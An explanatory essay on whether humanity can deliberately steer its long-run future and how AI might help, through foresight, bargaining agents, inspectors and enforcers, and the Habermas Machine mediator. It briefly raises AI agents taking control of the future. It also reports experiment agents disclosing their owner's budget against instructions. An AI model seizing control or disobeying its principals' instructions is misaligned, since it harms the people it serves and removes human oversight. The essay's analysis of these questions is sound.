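# Advanced AI as a means for humanity to steer its own trajectory

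## What does it mean for humanity to steer?

For most of their existence, humans lived by hunting and gathering. Almost everyone now depends on farming, and as far as anyone can tell, no person, council or generation decided to make this change. A small group of writers on the long-term future take this as a warning that the next change of that size might also happen without anyone choosing it. Some of them argue that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could let humanity choose the course of its own history by helping people foresee the effects of their actions, reach agreements and keep them. Others doubt that anyone can choose the course of a civilisation, or expect that whoever controlled the AI would choose in everyone else's name.

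The farming example comes from *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* (2023), a paper Guive Assadi wrote at the Centre for the Governance of AI. He explains the spread of farming by competition between groups. Farming yields more food than foraging on the same land, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win when they fought foragers over land. The foragers moved away, died or took up farming. After thousands of years nearly everybody farmed, although early farmers ate worse and fell ill more often than foragers did. Jared Diamond called the change the worst mistake humans ever made, but Assadi answers that it wasn't really a mistake, since nobody chose it.

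How well does this account hold up? Archaeologists have recently looked at both halves of it. On the competition, Cortell-Nicolau, Rivas and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic interactions between the last hunter-gatherers and the first farmers*, adapted a pair of equations that ecologists use for rival populations. With H for the number of foragers and F for the number of farmers, they read:

dH/dt = g₁H(1 − H/K₁) − d₁HF

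dF/dt = g₂F(1 − F/K₂) + a·d₁HF − d₂HF

The first term in each line is growth up to the number of people the land can support (K), and for the farmers it includes newcomers. The terms with d count the people each group loses through contact with the other, and a is the proportion of foragers who become farmers. The team fitted these equations to 229 radiocarbon dates from eastern Iberia, Denmark and the Japanese island of Kyushu. On average the foragers disappeared after about 340 years in Iberia, 520 in Kyushu and 735 in Denmark, though some foragers remained at the end of the period in more than half of the accepted Danish simulations.

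So growth and contact alone can reproduce the archaeological record, which supports Assadi's account. But the team picked regions where farming arrived mainly with migrants, and they considered only outcomes in which the farmers survive when fitting the model. The foragers counted as "lost" also include people who died of disease or left. Displacement by a larger population looks solid in these places, but the model cannot test the guess that farmers won by fighting.

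The claim that early farmers were "worse fed" than foragers is fair for some places but too strong as a general rule. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* (Parkinson, Stoddart and colleagues, 2023) estimates height and weight from several hundred skeletons in Italy and the surrounding islands, covering 30,000 years. Body size fell steeply around the arrival of farming there, some 8,100 years ago, and reached its lowest point about 1,600 years later. But it had already been shrinking for thousands of years before farming arrived, and studies in many other regions find a much weaker contrast between foragers and farmers. In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi claims only that the story is plausible. That is enough for his argument, which requires only that a change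 of this size could happen without anyone choosing it.

### When a future counts as chosen

A civilisation's trajectory is its long-run course, over centuries or more. Steering is a deliberate, far-sighted effort to choose that course rather than drift under forces nobody chose. Assadi calls one kind of drift an evolutionary future, in which competition between actors takes the world in a direction that "almost no one would have chosen".

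We need a test for whether humanity chose its future, because no future will be exactly what anybody wanted. Suppose half of the powerful states want to settle other planets, the other half want to leave them untouched, and they agree to settle two. Nobody is fully satisfied, but Assadi still counts the result as chosen because it was beforehand within the dominant actors' bargaining range, the set of agreements that every party prefers to no agreement.

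The word "before" matters because competition changes what people want as well as what they do, so the inhabitants of almost any future will probably find it reasonable. Assadi's main hypothetical is a world in which digital minds, programs that can think and easily copy themselves, do most of the work and make most of the decisions. The copies that work best multiply. Over many generations they might come to love their jobs and lose whatever doesn't help them do those jobs. In an extreme version from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, they lose conscious experience altogether. If such minds had preferences, they might well be content with all this, so the test relies on what the dominant actors would have said at the start.

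A future can involve competition without being evolutionary, since people can set up markets and elections on purpose to get something they want from the rivalry. An evolutionary future also isn't necessarily bad, though Assadi's definition is a little ambiguous here. In the Hear This Idea interview, he allows that farming may have been the better life, in which case people might have chosen it if asked. By the wording of his definition, its spread would then not count as evolutionary. But he adds that he really cares about whether choice was possible, which is the reading that matters for steering. By that standard, the spread of farming was evolutionary either way, because Stone Age people had no way to decide the matter together.

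Rich countries do many things that competition ought to punish, such as restricting nuclear power more heavily than coal. Assadi thinks this may be because present conditions are unusual. Incomes are far above subsistence, which leaves room for choices that put a country at a competitive disadvantage, and technology changes too fast for selection to eliminate the institutions that do badly at each stage. Both conditions could end. If technology eventually stagnates, whatever practices win at that level could stay dominant indefinitely. He sees three ways to escape competitive pressure: a world government, strong coordination among many actors, or a defensive advantage so large that groups can ignore their rivals. He leaves open whether anyone could ever know enough about the long run to choose well.

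### The Choice Transition

*The Choice Transition* (Owen Cotton-Barratt and Raymond Douglas, 2024) includes knowledge among the conditions it sets for steering. The essay describes how the best explanation of what was going on in the universe has changed. Ten billion years ago it would have been physics. Ten million years ago, on Earth, it would have been biological evolution, and ten thousand years ago, increasingly, the spread of ideas and customs. Each of these forces gave rise to the next without foresight of where it would lead. Humans can look ahead, but so far they do it well only for projects on the scale of a building or a vaccination campaign.

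On their account someone could steer at the largest scale if an agent, or a coalition of agents, with sufficient power met three conditions:

1. They have enough foresight to understand new forces and shape how these emerge.
2. They care significantly about long-term consequences.
3. They can coordinate to carry out what they think would be good.

The foragers of the farming example met none of these conditions on the scale that mattered. They didn't know how big the world was. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas regard the present shortfall as one of degree, since people today have some foresight, some concern for the long run and some ability to act together. The phrase "sufficient power" is outside the list but adds a fourth condition, the one that most determines who gets to steer.

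Where the conditions are missing, other things determine humanity's trajectory. Some are old choices that have become hard to undo, such as a constitution. John Adams, whom Assadi quotes, wrote in 1787 that if America's new institutions set out wrong, they would never find the right path again except by accident. Others are results of people's interactions that nobody chose. Many people like to eat meat, markets supply it as cheaply as they can, and the result is factory farming, which many of the same people may find repugnant. Still others are facts of nature, such as the physics and engineering that explain why we have solar panels but so far no cheap fusion reactors. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas acknowledge that the boundaries between these categories are blurry. For example, people designed the corporation as a legal form, but corporations compete under pressures that nobody designed.

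Cotton-Barratt and Douglas use "the Choice Transition" to mean the point at which deliberate steering controls which new forces shape the world. This requires the steerers to have enough control over outside forces to keep their position, and to understand and control the forces that arise from their own activity. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas expect the transition to be a drawn-out process like the Industrial Revolution, which people might recognise only in retrospect.

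They also spell out what the transition does not require.

- Omnipotence. A pre-industrial society with a robust enough ideology could in principle have managed it while still at the mercy of the weather, because what counts is control over new forces and not over everything.
- A single chooser. Many people with different values could do it, if they saw disruptive developments coming and could agree to head them off, and a liberal democracy with a well-informed electorate would qualify. It therefore differs from a singleton, Bostrom's term for a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level.
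- An end to new forces. These could go on appearing, provided that people understood and accepted them before they gained much influence. A new theory in ethics might become such a force, if the steerers were reflecting seriously on their values.

Cotton-Barratt and Douglas think that some such transition is very likely at some point, for some agent, and that it would probably be permanent, because a force that controls its own successors can keep them from replacing it. The claim of permanence is the weakest part of their argument. Elias Schmied, commenting under the essay, points out that the earlier forces, apart from the physical ones, were all roughly forms of Darwinian competition, so the steerers would have to control all competition, in every dimension, forever, including competition inside their own decision-making. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas do allow that foresight and coordination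 might never catch up with a world that keeps growing more complex.

Cotton-Barratt and Douglas claim that the transition would bring the world "for the first time" under forces that somebody deliberately chose. They qualify this by listing past efforts to shape the world on a large scale, including the framing of the US constitution, the abolition of slavery, the rise of communism and the founding of the United Nations. Some of these efforts succeeded, partly because of the people behind them. But the number and skill of the supporters don't explain very well which ones succeeded, and all of them had important consequences that no one expected. Assadi adds the example of international limits on CFCs, which damage the ozone layer. States agreed to those limits without any world authority to compel them.

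The anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow raise a different challenge, because they think deliberate choice is much older than this. *Do Things Have to Be This Way?* (Graeber and Wengrow, 2021) describes the world before farming as one of "bold social experiments" and treats the capacity to decide together how to live as part of what makes people human. In *The Dawn of Everything*, the book the essay comes from, they argue that many societies knew how to farm and refused, or farmed for centuries and then stopped. If so, farming was at least sometimes a choice.

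In *A False Dawn?*, a review of the book, the historian Sumit Guha objects that early farming was unproductive and easy to attack, so drought or raiders could end it without anyone deciding to stop. Even in medieval Europe, a field returned only three or four grains for each one sown. He may be right about many of the cases. But even if Graeber and Wengrow are right about all of them, a society that gives up farming chooses only for itself, and neighboring farmers go on multiplying. Graeber and Wengrow describe self-government within single societies, so "for the first time" can still be accurate as long as it refers to the world as a whole.

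### Six ways AI could matter

Cotton-Barratt and Douglas see six routes by which AI could affect such a transition, and not all of them help.

1. Better foresight: AI systems could help people to understand how their actions affect the future and to find plans that serve long-term goals.
2. Better coordination: AI assistants could negotiate on behalf of people and organisations, inspect compliance without leaking secrets, and enforce what the parties agree.
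3. AI as a steerer: AI agents could end up in control of some or all of the future, alone or blended with human organisations such as companies and governments.
4. Concentration of power: if machines do most of the work, workers lose economic leverage and elites have less reason to share power with them.
5. Stronger competition: very capable AI systems working for narrow goals could create pressures that squeeze out anyone who pursues something other than efficiency and growth.
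6. Speed: if AI automates research, all of this could happen quickly, perhaps soon after the arrival of transformative AI.

These arguments rest on plausibility, and the essay offers no measurements to support them. The essay also treats concentration of power as making a transition more likely, because coordination is easier when fewer people have to agree. The same concentration can thus bring steering closer while leaving most of humanity out of it. *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (Cotton-Barratt et al., 2026) still describes AI development as short of foresight and coordination, and proposes specialised AI tools to improve both.

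### Three questions to keep apart

Much of the disagreement about steering comes from treating three separate questions as one: whether anyone can steer, whether humanity as a whole or only part of it is steering, and whether the result is good.

Answering yes to the first question does not answer the other two. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas list possible steerers that include a democratic world republic, a single dominant state, an immortal dictator and an AI overlord, and any of these could complete a Choice Transition. Assadi is even looser about who counts as humanity. He imagines artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does almost all human labour more cheaply or better than people do, preserving a civilisation's values indefinitely. On his account, humanity would still have chosen its future in that case, provided that a group of people had once settled which goals the AGIs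 would pursue. Most people outside that group would not say that humanity had chosen. His bargaining-range test has the same problem, since it covers only the dominant actors, and a future that three dominant governments agreed among themselves would pass.

That gap is why it helps to distinguish the steering mechanism, meaning the institutions and AI systems through which people make and carry out collective choices, from the people it is meant to serve. Capture happens when only some of those people control the mechanism. That group can also be a single generation. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas quote C. S. Lewis, who warned in *The Abolition of Man* that if one generation really gained the power to shape its descendants as it pleased, "all men who live after it are the patients of that power". A vote of everyone alive would not solve this problem, because the descendants could not vote. The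 worry is strongest when the choice leads to lock-in, a state in which values or institutions become permanent or nearly so. It is part of the case for a long reflection, a period in which a safe humanity would work out its values before doing anything irreversible.

Whether humanity steers is also separate from whether the result is good. A democratic state can vote for something bad, as Assadi remarks in the interview, and then humanity, or that part of it, has steered badly. Good things can also come about without steering. Assadi notes in his paper that the present world contains many of them, and it is largely the product of processes that nobody directed.

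## How could AI make agreement easier?

Parties that steer together have to find an agreement within their bargaining range and then keep to it. They often fail, even when all of them would gain. War is a good case for studying this failure because it destroys things the two sides could have shared.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why rational states would ever fight. However a war ends, both sides would have done better to agree on the same outcome beforehand and save the lives and money. Scholars often explain war by the lack of a world government, or by each side's belief that it will gain more than it loses. Fearon argues that neither explains why the sides don't strike a bargain instead. He leaves out wars that leaders start irrationally, and wars they start because they will profit while others bear the losses. Better bargaining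 wouldn't prevent the second kind, because those leaders aren't passing up a better deal.

### A worked example

Suppose two states, A and B, contest territory worth 100. A war would cost each of them 10, A would win it with probability 0.6, and the winner would take everything. On average, then, war is worth this much to each side:

A: 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50

B: 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30

A gains from any deal that gives it more than 50, and B gains from any deal that leaves it more than 30. Any share for A between 50 and 70 is therefore better for both than fighting. With the prize set to 1, p for A's chance of winning and c for each side's costs, Fearon writes the range as

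p − c_A < A's share < p + c_B

The range is as wide as the two sides' costs of war added together, so whenever war costs anything, some deal is better for both. This result requires that neither side likes gambling with its territory and that they can divide the prize finely. Fearon thinks the second condition nearly always holds in principle, because states can pay each other, trade concessions on other issues or take turns. For example, the United States bought Louisiana from France, and Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. When states refuse such solutions, he suspects the cause is domestic politics rather than the nature of the disputed object.

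If B wrongly believes that A would win with probability 0.3, B values war at 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 and offers A at most 40. A wants at least 50, so the deal fails. If B instead put the probability at 0.45, it would offer up to 55, and both sides would accept a deal that gives A between 50 and 55. Agreement becomes impossible only when the two estimates differ by more than the combined cost of war, which is 0.2 of the prize here.

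Fearon points out that two rational states with the same information should reach the same estimate, so their disagreement must come from something that one knows and the other doesn't. A could try to correct B by sharing what it knows, but B has little reason to believe A, because a weak A would also claim to be strong to get a better offer. A may also be unable to prove its strength safely. If its advantage is a secret weapon, showing the weapon to B lets B prepare for it.

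An inspector whom both sides trust would solve this problem. Once B accepts that the true figure is 0.6, it again values war at 30 and will give A up to 70, so both sides would again accept any agreement that gives A between 50 and 70.

The same inspector doesn't help when power is about to shift. Suppose both states know that A would win a war with probability 0.6 today and 0.9 next year. War next year will be worth 80 to A, so A will reopen any earlier deal that gives it less, leaving B with at most 20. B expects 30 from fighting now, so it attacks. Both states would have preferred a permanent split of 60 for A and 40 for B, but A can't bind its future self to honour one. Verification doesn't solve this problem because neither state is mistaken about the odds. It could even cause the war if B learned of the coming shift only from the inspection.

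This example assumes that a war would settle the matter for good and that A can't pay B in advance with something it couldn't take back. An advance of a little more than 10 could be enough to keep the peace. The shift also has to be large, since with these costs B attacks only if A's chance of winning will rise by more than 0.2. Fearon calls this a commitment problem and argues that it explains preventive war better than growing power alone does.

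Advanced AI could cause such a shift. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's two obstacles to the period before one state develops artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It concludes that both obstacles, especially the commitment problem, add to a significant risk of pre-emptive war. So AI might help states reach agreements, but it could also give a lagging state a reason to attack before any agreement takes hold.

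### Which obstacle each remedy removes

Negotiation, inspection and enforcement, the three services that Cotton-Barratt and Douglas hope to get from AI assistants, work on different obstacles.

Using AI to negotiate reduces the effort of finding a counterpart, comparing options and writing down terms, but it removes neither of Fearon's two obstacles to agreement. A and B already know each other and are already talking, and a faster negotiator would still leave B with the wrong estimate. Between states, comparing more options could help with disputes that look indivisible. An assistant could search thousands of packages that combine money, borders, trade and timing, where a team of diplomats might compare a few dozen. If Fearon is right that domestic politics usually blocks such packages, the assistant would also have to find one that both publics accept.

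AI agents that are deleted after seeing secrets would address the problem of private information. The two states would agree on an AI system, examine it together and run it on hardware that neither can tamper with. A would show it the evidence about the secret weapon, and the system would report only an estimate of A's chance of winning. The operators would then delete the system and everything A had shown it, whereas a human inspector cannot forget on demand.

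The arrangement still has weak points. B has to believe that A didn't plant a bias in the system, and both have to believe that the deletion is real. A could also feed the system forged documents, since a program in a sealed room can check whether evidence is consistent but not whether the weapon exists. The private information Fearon describes also includes resolve, meaning how much a state is willing to suffer to get what it wants, and there may be no document that proves it.

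AI inspectors that keep working after an agreement is signed would help with both obstacles. They could watch factories, laboratories or computing centres all the time and report only violations, which might make states readier to let them in. Early warning also makes some promises believable, because a state gains less from cheating if its rival can react before the cheating gives it an advantage. This helps with a promise not to build something in secret, but does little about a state that grows stronger in the open, as A does in the example, and then demands new terms.

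That case needs an enforcer. A and B could jointly give an AI system control over something valuable to both, such as deposited money or access to computing power, and instruct it to use that control against whichever of them broke the agreement. A holds 60 under the deal. Next year it could expect 80 from fighting, and by threatening to fight it could extract almost 100, since war would then be worth nothing to B. To be safe, the enforcer must be able to impose a loss of about 40 on A, even after A has become stronger. If A's new strength comes from better AI, an enforcer that both sides built before the shift may no longer be strong enough to do this.

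The states would therefore have to set up the enforcer early, while each still needs the other's consent. But at that point B may not yet see the danger, and A has the most reason to wait. An enforcer strong enough to restrain the stronger state would also be a formidable power itself, so it matters a great deal who controls it.

### Bargaining among millions of people

Unlike war between two states, many of the things that shape a civilisation, such as pollution, traffic and factory farming, involve millions of people who never negotiate with one another. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), Séb Krier argued that personal AI agents could let people bargain over such matters directly. Krier leads frontier policy development at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

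Krier starts from the economist Ronald Coase's argument that if bargaining were easy, people could settle conflicts like pollution privately. Suppose a factory earns 100 from a process that does 60 worth of harm to its neighbour. If the factory pays the neighbour between 60 and 100, both are better off than they would be under a ban. They usually don't reach this deal because of transaction costs, the effort of finding the people affected, negotiating with them and enforcing the result. Krier thinks governments impose blunt rules largely because these costs have been too high for anything better, and that AI agents could make the costs very small.

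In Krier's proposal, each person would have an agent that learns what its owner cares about and negotiates with other people's agents. If a child on your street has asthma, the residents' agents would quote a high price to diesel trucks, and a delivery company's agent would compare that price with the cost of a detour. A neighbour in labour would drive through free. Ten thousand people living near a factory could form a bargaining group almost instantly and name a single price for accepting more emissions. Automated escrow, which holds a payment until both sides have done their part, would replace most lawsuits. Krier would settle some questions, such as the character of a neighbourhood, by equal vote instead of payment.

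Escrow is a small version of the AI enforcer. Both work because a party that breaks the agreement loses more than it gains. So Krier's proposal is strongest for small, repeated dealings over things people can price and hold on deposit.

Krier worries about a homeowner who demands an absurd sum to let a building project go ahead. He proposes a bargaining club in which each owner privately enters the lowest payment they would accept. Software combines the entries into one offer to the developer, and everyone receives the same price if the deal goes through. Krier says owners then do best by entering their true minimum, because a higher number doesn't raise their payment and might prevent the deal. That is true for most owners but not for the one with the highest minimum, whose entry sets the price. If three owners would accept 10, 20 and 40, the common price must be at least 40. If the third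 owner suspects that the developer could afford 60 each, she has a reason to enter 60.

This is Fearon's private information problem again, and easier communication doesn't remove it. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, the economists and computer scientists Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) cite a theorem that when people bargain with private information, no set of rules can guarantee both that they make every worthwhile trade and that honesty is in everyone's interest. Krier also proposes a fee on high claims as a safeguard. The fee discourages bluffing, but it also charges the owner who really does love her house.

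Groups of three or more face another difficulty, which economists call the empty core. Suppose any two of three parties can share 100 and leave the third with nothing. A and B agree on 50 each. C then offers A 60 and keeps 40, so B, left with nothing, offers C 50. However the parties divide the 100, some pair could do better on its own, so no deal lasts. *The Coase Theorem and Ideal Exchanges* (2025) treats this "endless recontracting" as a direct challenge to broad readings of Coase, though Coase replied that such examples hadn't changed his views. Faster agents would only repeat the cycle more quickly. To stop it, someone has to set rules about who may form a coalition and when a deal becomes final. Krier accepts that his agents would need institutions above them, but he hopes these can be voluntary.

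Private companies could also prevent AI agents from bargaining on people's behalf. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, describe how online platforms block or slow down their users' agents, often without saying so. In Amazon's case against the AI company Perplexity, a US court seems to be moving towards requiring an agent to have the platform's permission as well as the user's. Pattison and colleagues want the law to presume that people may use an agent wherever they may go themselves. Without a rule like this, a person's agent could bargain only with parties that chose to let it in.

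The largest limit, which Krier concedes, is that people with political power can't credibly promise not to use it against others later, a point he draws from the economist Daron Acemoglu. A government could accept payment from its citizens today for giving up some power, then take the power back tomorrow. State A has this problem in the worked example, and no reduction in transaction costs helps with it.

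### What happens when AI agents bargain

The experiments so far test only part of this. Qian and colleagues paid 216 people to trade coloured chips in groups of three. Each player began with ten chips of every colour. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player had a secret value, between 10 cents and a dollar, for each of the other colours. Over nine turns, players proposed swaps, which the others could accept or decline. The researchers also had AI agents play the same games from the same starting positions, and compared all the results with the largest total gain possible for a planner who knew every secret value.

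| Players | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| People | 59% with three colours |
| GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI | 62% with three colours |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, a language model from Google | 42–45% across all versions |
| Bayesian agents | 74–80% across all versions |

The Bayesian agents were programs that the researchers wrote for this game. Each one kept a list of the values its opponents might have, removed those that their decisions ruled out, and proposed the trade with the highest expected gain for itself. These agents asked for more chips than they offered and were often refused, but they still did best. People tended to swap one chip for one chip, which looks fair but misses possible gains. GPT-4o offered many chips for few, and other copies of GPT-4o usually accepted. The experiment never mixed people and AI agents in one group, so it's hard to know how such generosity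 would fare against a tougher opponent. The models date from 2024, and later ones may well bargain differently.

People and agents shared a game in *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), an experiment in which 243 people played the chip game in groups of three. Everyone played three games in random order, each with a different form of help from Gemini 2.5 Flash. An adviser suggested a move that the player could accept or change. A coach commented on a move the player had drafted. A delegate made the move itself, and the player couldn't veto it. Players could ignore the AI on any turn, and nobody could see whether the others were using it.

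When asked which form of help they would choose for another game, 44% of players chose the adviser, 19% the delegate and 15% the coach, while 21% wanted no AI. Yet only the delegate seemed to raise the groups' earnings, by about 8 percentage points of the possible gain. Players with an adviser rewrote 29% of the offers they had asked it for, and when they changed the size of the trade, they usually made it smaller. Players with a coach changed their drafted offer less than a third of the time. The researchers call this a human filter, because people moved good suggestions closer to the cautious trades they would have made anyway.

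The gain from delegation is less certain than it sounds. Its p-value is 0.033, but it rises to 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05, once the researchers correct for having tested three forms of help. The comparison group had played in the earlier experiment and was not randomly assigned. The adviser and the coach also used up part of each player's 60-second turn while the model was thinking, which may have pushed players into hasty choices. In simulation, groups made up entirely of agents beat the human groups by only about 6 points, yet groups that used the delegate for roughly half of their offers gained 8, so chance probably accounts for some of the gain.

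People who never used the delegate in games where it was available earned 22% more than people in the human-only games. This could mean that good offers from a few agents improve the market for everyone. The researchers warn that skilled bargainers may have preferred to play without the delegate, and this result is also not statistically significant after the correction.

### When one side has the better agent

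In the chip game, everybody had access to the same model. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, studied what happens when the two sides have different models. They had language models, with no human participants, bargain with each other over real products, from electronics to cars and houses. The seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, the buyer's agent had a budget, and they had up to 30 rounds to agree.

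The team treated DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and compared it with three weaker ones on 39 negotiations that every pairing had completed. When a weak model bought from the strong one, it paid 1 to 2% more than the strong model paid when buying from itself. When a weak model sold to the strong one, it received 9.5% less on average, and the worst of the three received 14% less. These figures are shares of the sale price, so the seller's profit would fall by a larger proportion. The average price was about $1.4 million, so houses must dominate the result. Such differences could matter a lot to a family selling its home, and they would add up if large companies routinely had better agents than their customers.

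Weak agents also made mistakes that didn't depend on a clever opponent. One small model agreed to prices above the buyer's budget in about 12% of cases, while the best models did so in fewer than 1%. Some buyers' agents revealed their budget when the seller asked, against instructions, and then paid more than the list price. Others kept haggling until the rounds ran out, although the seller had named its final price. In Fearon's terms, these agents gave away their owner's private information, accepted deals outside their owner's bargaining range, or couldn't tell that no range existed. Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes, but better models for everyone wouldn't by themselves close the gap between the best agent and an ordinary one. Within one family of models, the larger versions got better prices both as buyers and as sellers.

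### From chips to states

Players in *Choose Your Agent* earned an average bonus of only about $4.50, so the game is a weak guide to negotiations over territory or survival. People who hesitate to let a program trade their chips might refuse to let one trade their country's security, and would have better reasons to. The players were also strangers who met for under an hour and couldn't talk freely, whereas states remember past dealings and expect to meet again. Between states, the kind of fair-looking swap that cost players money in the chip game might earn trust that is worth more than the lost gains. Zhu, Thain and colleagues raise this possibility, and add that the agents' good results might vanish if people knew they were dealing with a machine.

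The experiments also gave each player a fixed list of values, so the agents did not have to do the harder job of finding out what their owners want. A government's agent would have to do that for millions of people who disagree. Cosmos Institute's *Coasean bargaining in the real world* announces a large live experiment with AI agents under more natural conditions, at a gathering called Edge Esmeralda, but reports no results.

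The chip game shows that people leave a large part of the available gains unclaimed even when the only obstacles to trade are secret values and their own habits. That supports the hope that AI could help with private information. The game offers no evidence about commitment, because the software carried out every accepted trade immediately and nobody could reverse one. None of these experiments let a player grow more powerful and go back on an earlier bargain, which is the situation in which state B decides to attack.

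## Do AI mediators help groups agree?

The players in the chip games knew what each chip was worth to them, but people who have to settle a question like the voting age have opinions instead. Before they can act, someone has to find a position that most of them can accept, which can take a very long time. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, give the example of the rules for allocating donated kidneys in the United States. Patients and advocates objected to the old rules, took part in many rounds of consultation, and helped produce a new formula that weighs ten factors. Doctors and patient groups praised the result, but the process took 20 years.

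An AI mediator is a system that drafts or selects statements for a group based on its members' views. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in *Science* (2024). They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas because, on their reading, he held that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree.

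### How the Habermas Machine works

A group of up to five people gets a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The members never meet or write to each other. The procedure takes about 15 minutes per question.

1. Each member privately writes a short paragraph that gives an opinion and the reasons for it.
2. A generative model, which is a language model trained to write group statements, produces many candidates (32, for example) that combine the opinions in different ways.
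3. Another language model, the personalised reward model, uses each member's paragraph to predict how strongly that member would agree with each candidate. Software turns the predictions into one ranking per person.
4. The software combines these rankings as if they were ballots in an election, and the statements that do best go to the group.
5. The members rank those statements themselves, and the winner becomes the group's first statement.
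6. Each member writes a critique of the first statement.
7. The system produces revised candidates from the opinions, the first statement and the critiques, and runs the simulated election again. The members then rank the revised statements it selects.
8. The members choose between the first statement and the winning revision.

The two models began as copies of Chinchilla, a general language model that was fairly small and already dated. The team trained the reward model on rankings from earlier participants, and the generative model on statements that participants had rated highly. After this training, the reward model predicted people's preferences better than a large, up-to-date model that had not been specially trained.

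The team also ran the system with parts removed, a test called ablation, and found that the simulated election in steps 3 and 4 contributed most to how highly people endorsed the statements. So writing a paragraph that sounds fair seems to be easier than knowing which of several fair-sounding paragraphs a particular group will accept.

The members' vote in step 5 only partly checks the predictions. If the reward model predicts someone's preferences wrongly, she may never see the statements she would have liked. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge this risk and note that language models may predict less accurately for people who don't naturally write in standard English. They also say that the 2024 system avoided exact duplicates but did nothing else to keep the candidates varied.

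### Counting the ballots

The system converts its predictions into rankings because adding up scores gives an advantage to people who exaggerate. An earlier version from 2022 used scores. Depending on the setting, it chose the statement with the highest average agreement or the one that the most dissatisfied member liked best. Suppose that two members rate statement P at 5 out of 7 and statement Q at 4, while a third member rates P at 3 and Q at 4. P wins by 13 points to 12. If the third member exaggerates and gives P a 1 and Q a 7, Q wins by 15 to 11. With rankings, P wins by two votes to one in both cases.

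Rankings have a problem of their own, because majorities can run in a circle. Take seven people and three statements:

| Number of people | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 3 | A, B, C |
| 2 | B, C, A |
| 2 | C, A, B |

Five of the seven prefer A to B, five prefer B to C, and four prefer C to A. Whichever statement the group picks, a majority would prefer a different one.

The Habermas Machine handles such cases with the Schulze method, which uses chains of majorities as well as direct comparisons. A chain is as strong as its smallest majority, and one statement ranks above another if the strongest chain from it to the other is stronger than the strongest chain back.

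- A against B: A beats B directly with 5 votes. The way back goes from B to C with 5 votes and from C to A with 4, so its strength is 4. A ranks above B.
- A against C: A beats B with 5 votes and B beats C with 5, so the chain from A to C has a strength of 5. C beats A directly with only 4. A ranks above C.

When three statements form a circle, the method in effect sets aside the narrowest majority, here the 4–3 vote for C over A, so A wins. This is a sensible way to break a circle, but four of the seven people still get a statement they like less than C.

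### What the experiments found

Tessler and colleagues studied 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Participants preferred the AI mediator's statements to those of human mediators, even when the team controlled for length, and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased.

However, the human mediators were not professionals. According to Data Phoenix's *DeepMind researchers trained an AI to see if it could mediate discussions*, the researchers formed groups of six and picked one member at random to write the group statement, which was not then critiqued and revised. The result therefore shows that the machine does better than an ordinary person given a few minutes. A trained mediator who could talk to the members and ask about the reasons for their objections would be harder to beat. The DeepMind team emphasizes speed more than beating humans, since the machine takes seconds to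 do what took the human mediators several minutes.

Group members also disagreed less after the procedure than before it. When people exchanged views directly, without a mediator, their positions did not converge in this way, according to a summary of the study that Pearce quotes in *What if everybody argued at the same time?* This makes it unlikely that people converged simply because they had spent more time on the question or seen other opinions.

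There are still two possible explanations for the convergence. People may have found a good argument in the statement that they hadn't considered, or they may have learned from it where the rest of the group stood and moved closer to fit in. Data Phoenix reports that opinions shifted noticeably towards the majority, which would fit either explanation. The team also found no statistical relationship between slant in the machine's statements and the changes of opinion. This is evidence against the idea that biased text persuaded people, but not against conformity.

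To see whose views ended up in the statements, the team used text embeddings, which represent texts with similar meanings as similar lists of numbers. This let them measure how close each group statement was to the majority's and the minority's opinions. The first statements gave each side weight in proportion to its size, so a lone dissenter in a group of five would count for about a fifth. The statements revised after the critiques gave minorities more weight than their share of the group, perhaps because people who dislike a draft have more to write about it.

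Whether giving dissenters extra weight is a flaw depends on what the group wants. It can keep a majority from ignoring them, but members of the majority might object if they knew about it. The statements moved towards the minority while people's opinions moved towards the majority, so a statement could represent a dissenter's objection well even as the dissenter became less convinced of it.

Most of these participants came from an online research platform, and the sample of 2,110 people used to train the system had too few members over 65. The team therefore also ran a virtual citizens' assembly, in which people selected by lot to reflect the population discuss a public question. The Sortition Foundation, a British organisation that does such selections, helped the team recruit a representative sample of the UK population, and the main findings held.

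On some topics, separate groups in the assembly moved in the same direction. This fits the view that people were responding to the better argument, since groups that followed their own majorities might have drifted apart. But the same machine mediated every group, so its slant could also have produced a shared shift. The lack of a relationship between slant and changes of opinion makes this less likely.

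### Trust in a neutral machine

Participants thought the machine's statements were less biased than those of human mediators, but some critics doubt that it deserves this reputation. In a May 2025 letter in *Science*, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg argued that people may trust the system because they misunderstand the choices behind it. MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)* lists the ranking method and the tuning of the models among these choices. Pearce quotes the letter's main point about voting, that different procedures can produce "very different collective choices from the same inputs".

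Suppose the last two of the seven people rank the statements C, B, A instead of C, A, B. If the group counts only first places, A wins with three votes against two each for B and C. Under the Schulze method B wins, because four people prefer B to A and five prefer B to C. Both rules count every ballot equally, and both sound neutral when described. A group that saw only the winning statement would not know that a different, equally respectable rule would have picked another one.

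Tessler and colleagues first presented their 2026 paper in April 2025, a month before the letter appeared, and they don't discuss the letter. But they regard the counting rule as something people can inspect and adjust, for example to give minorities a stronger voice. They also want to show participants what the reward model predicts about them, so that participants can correct its mistakes.

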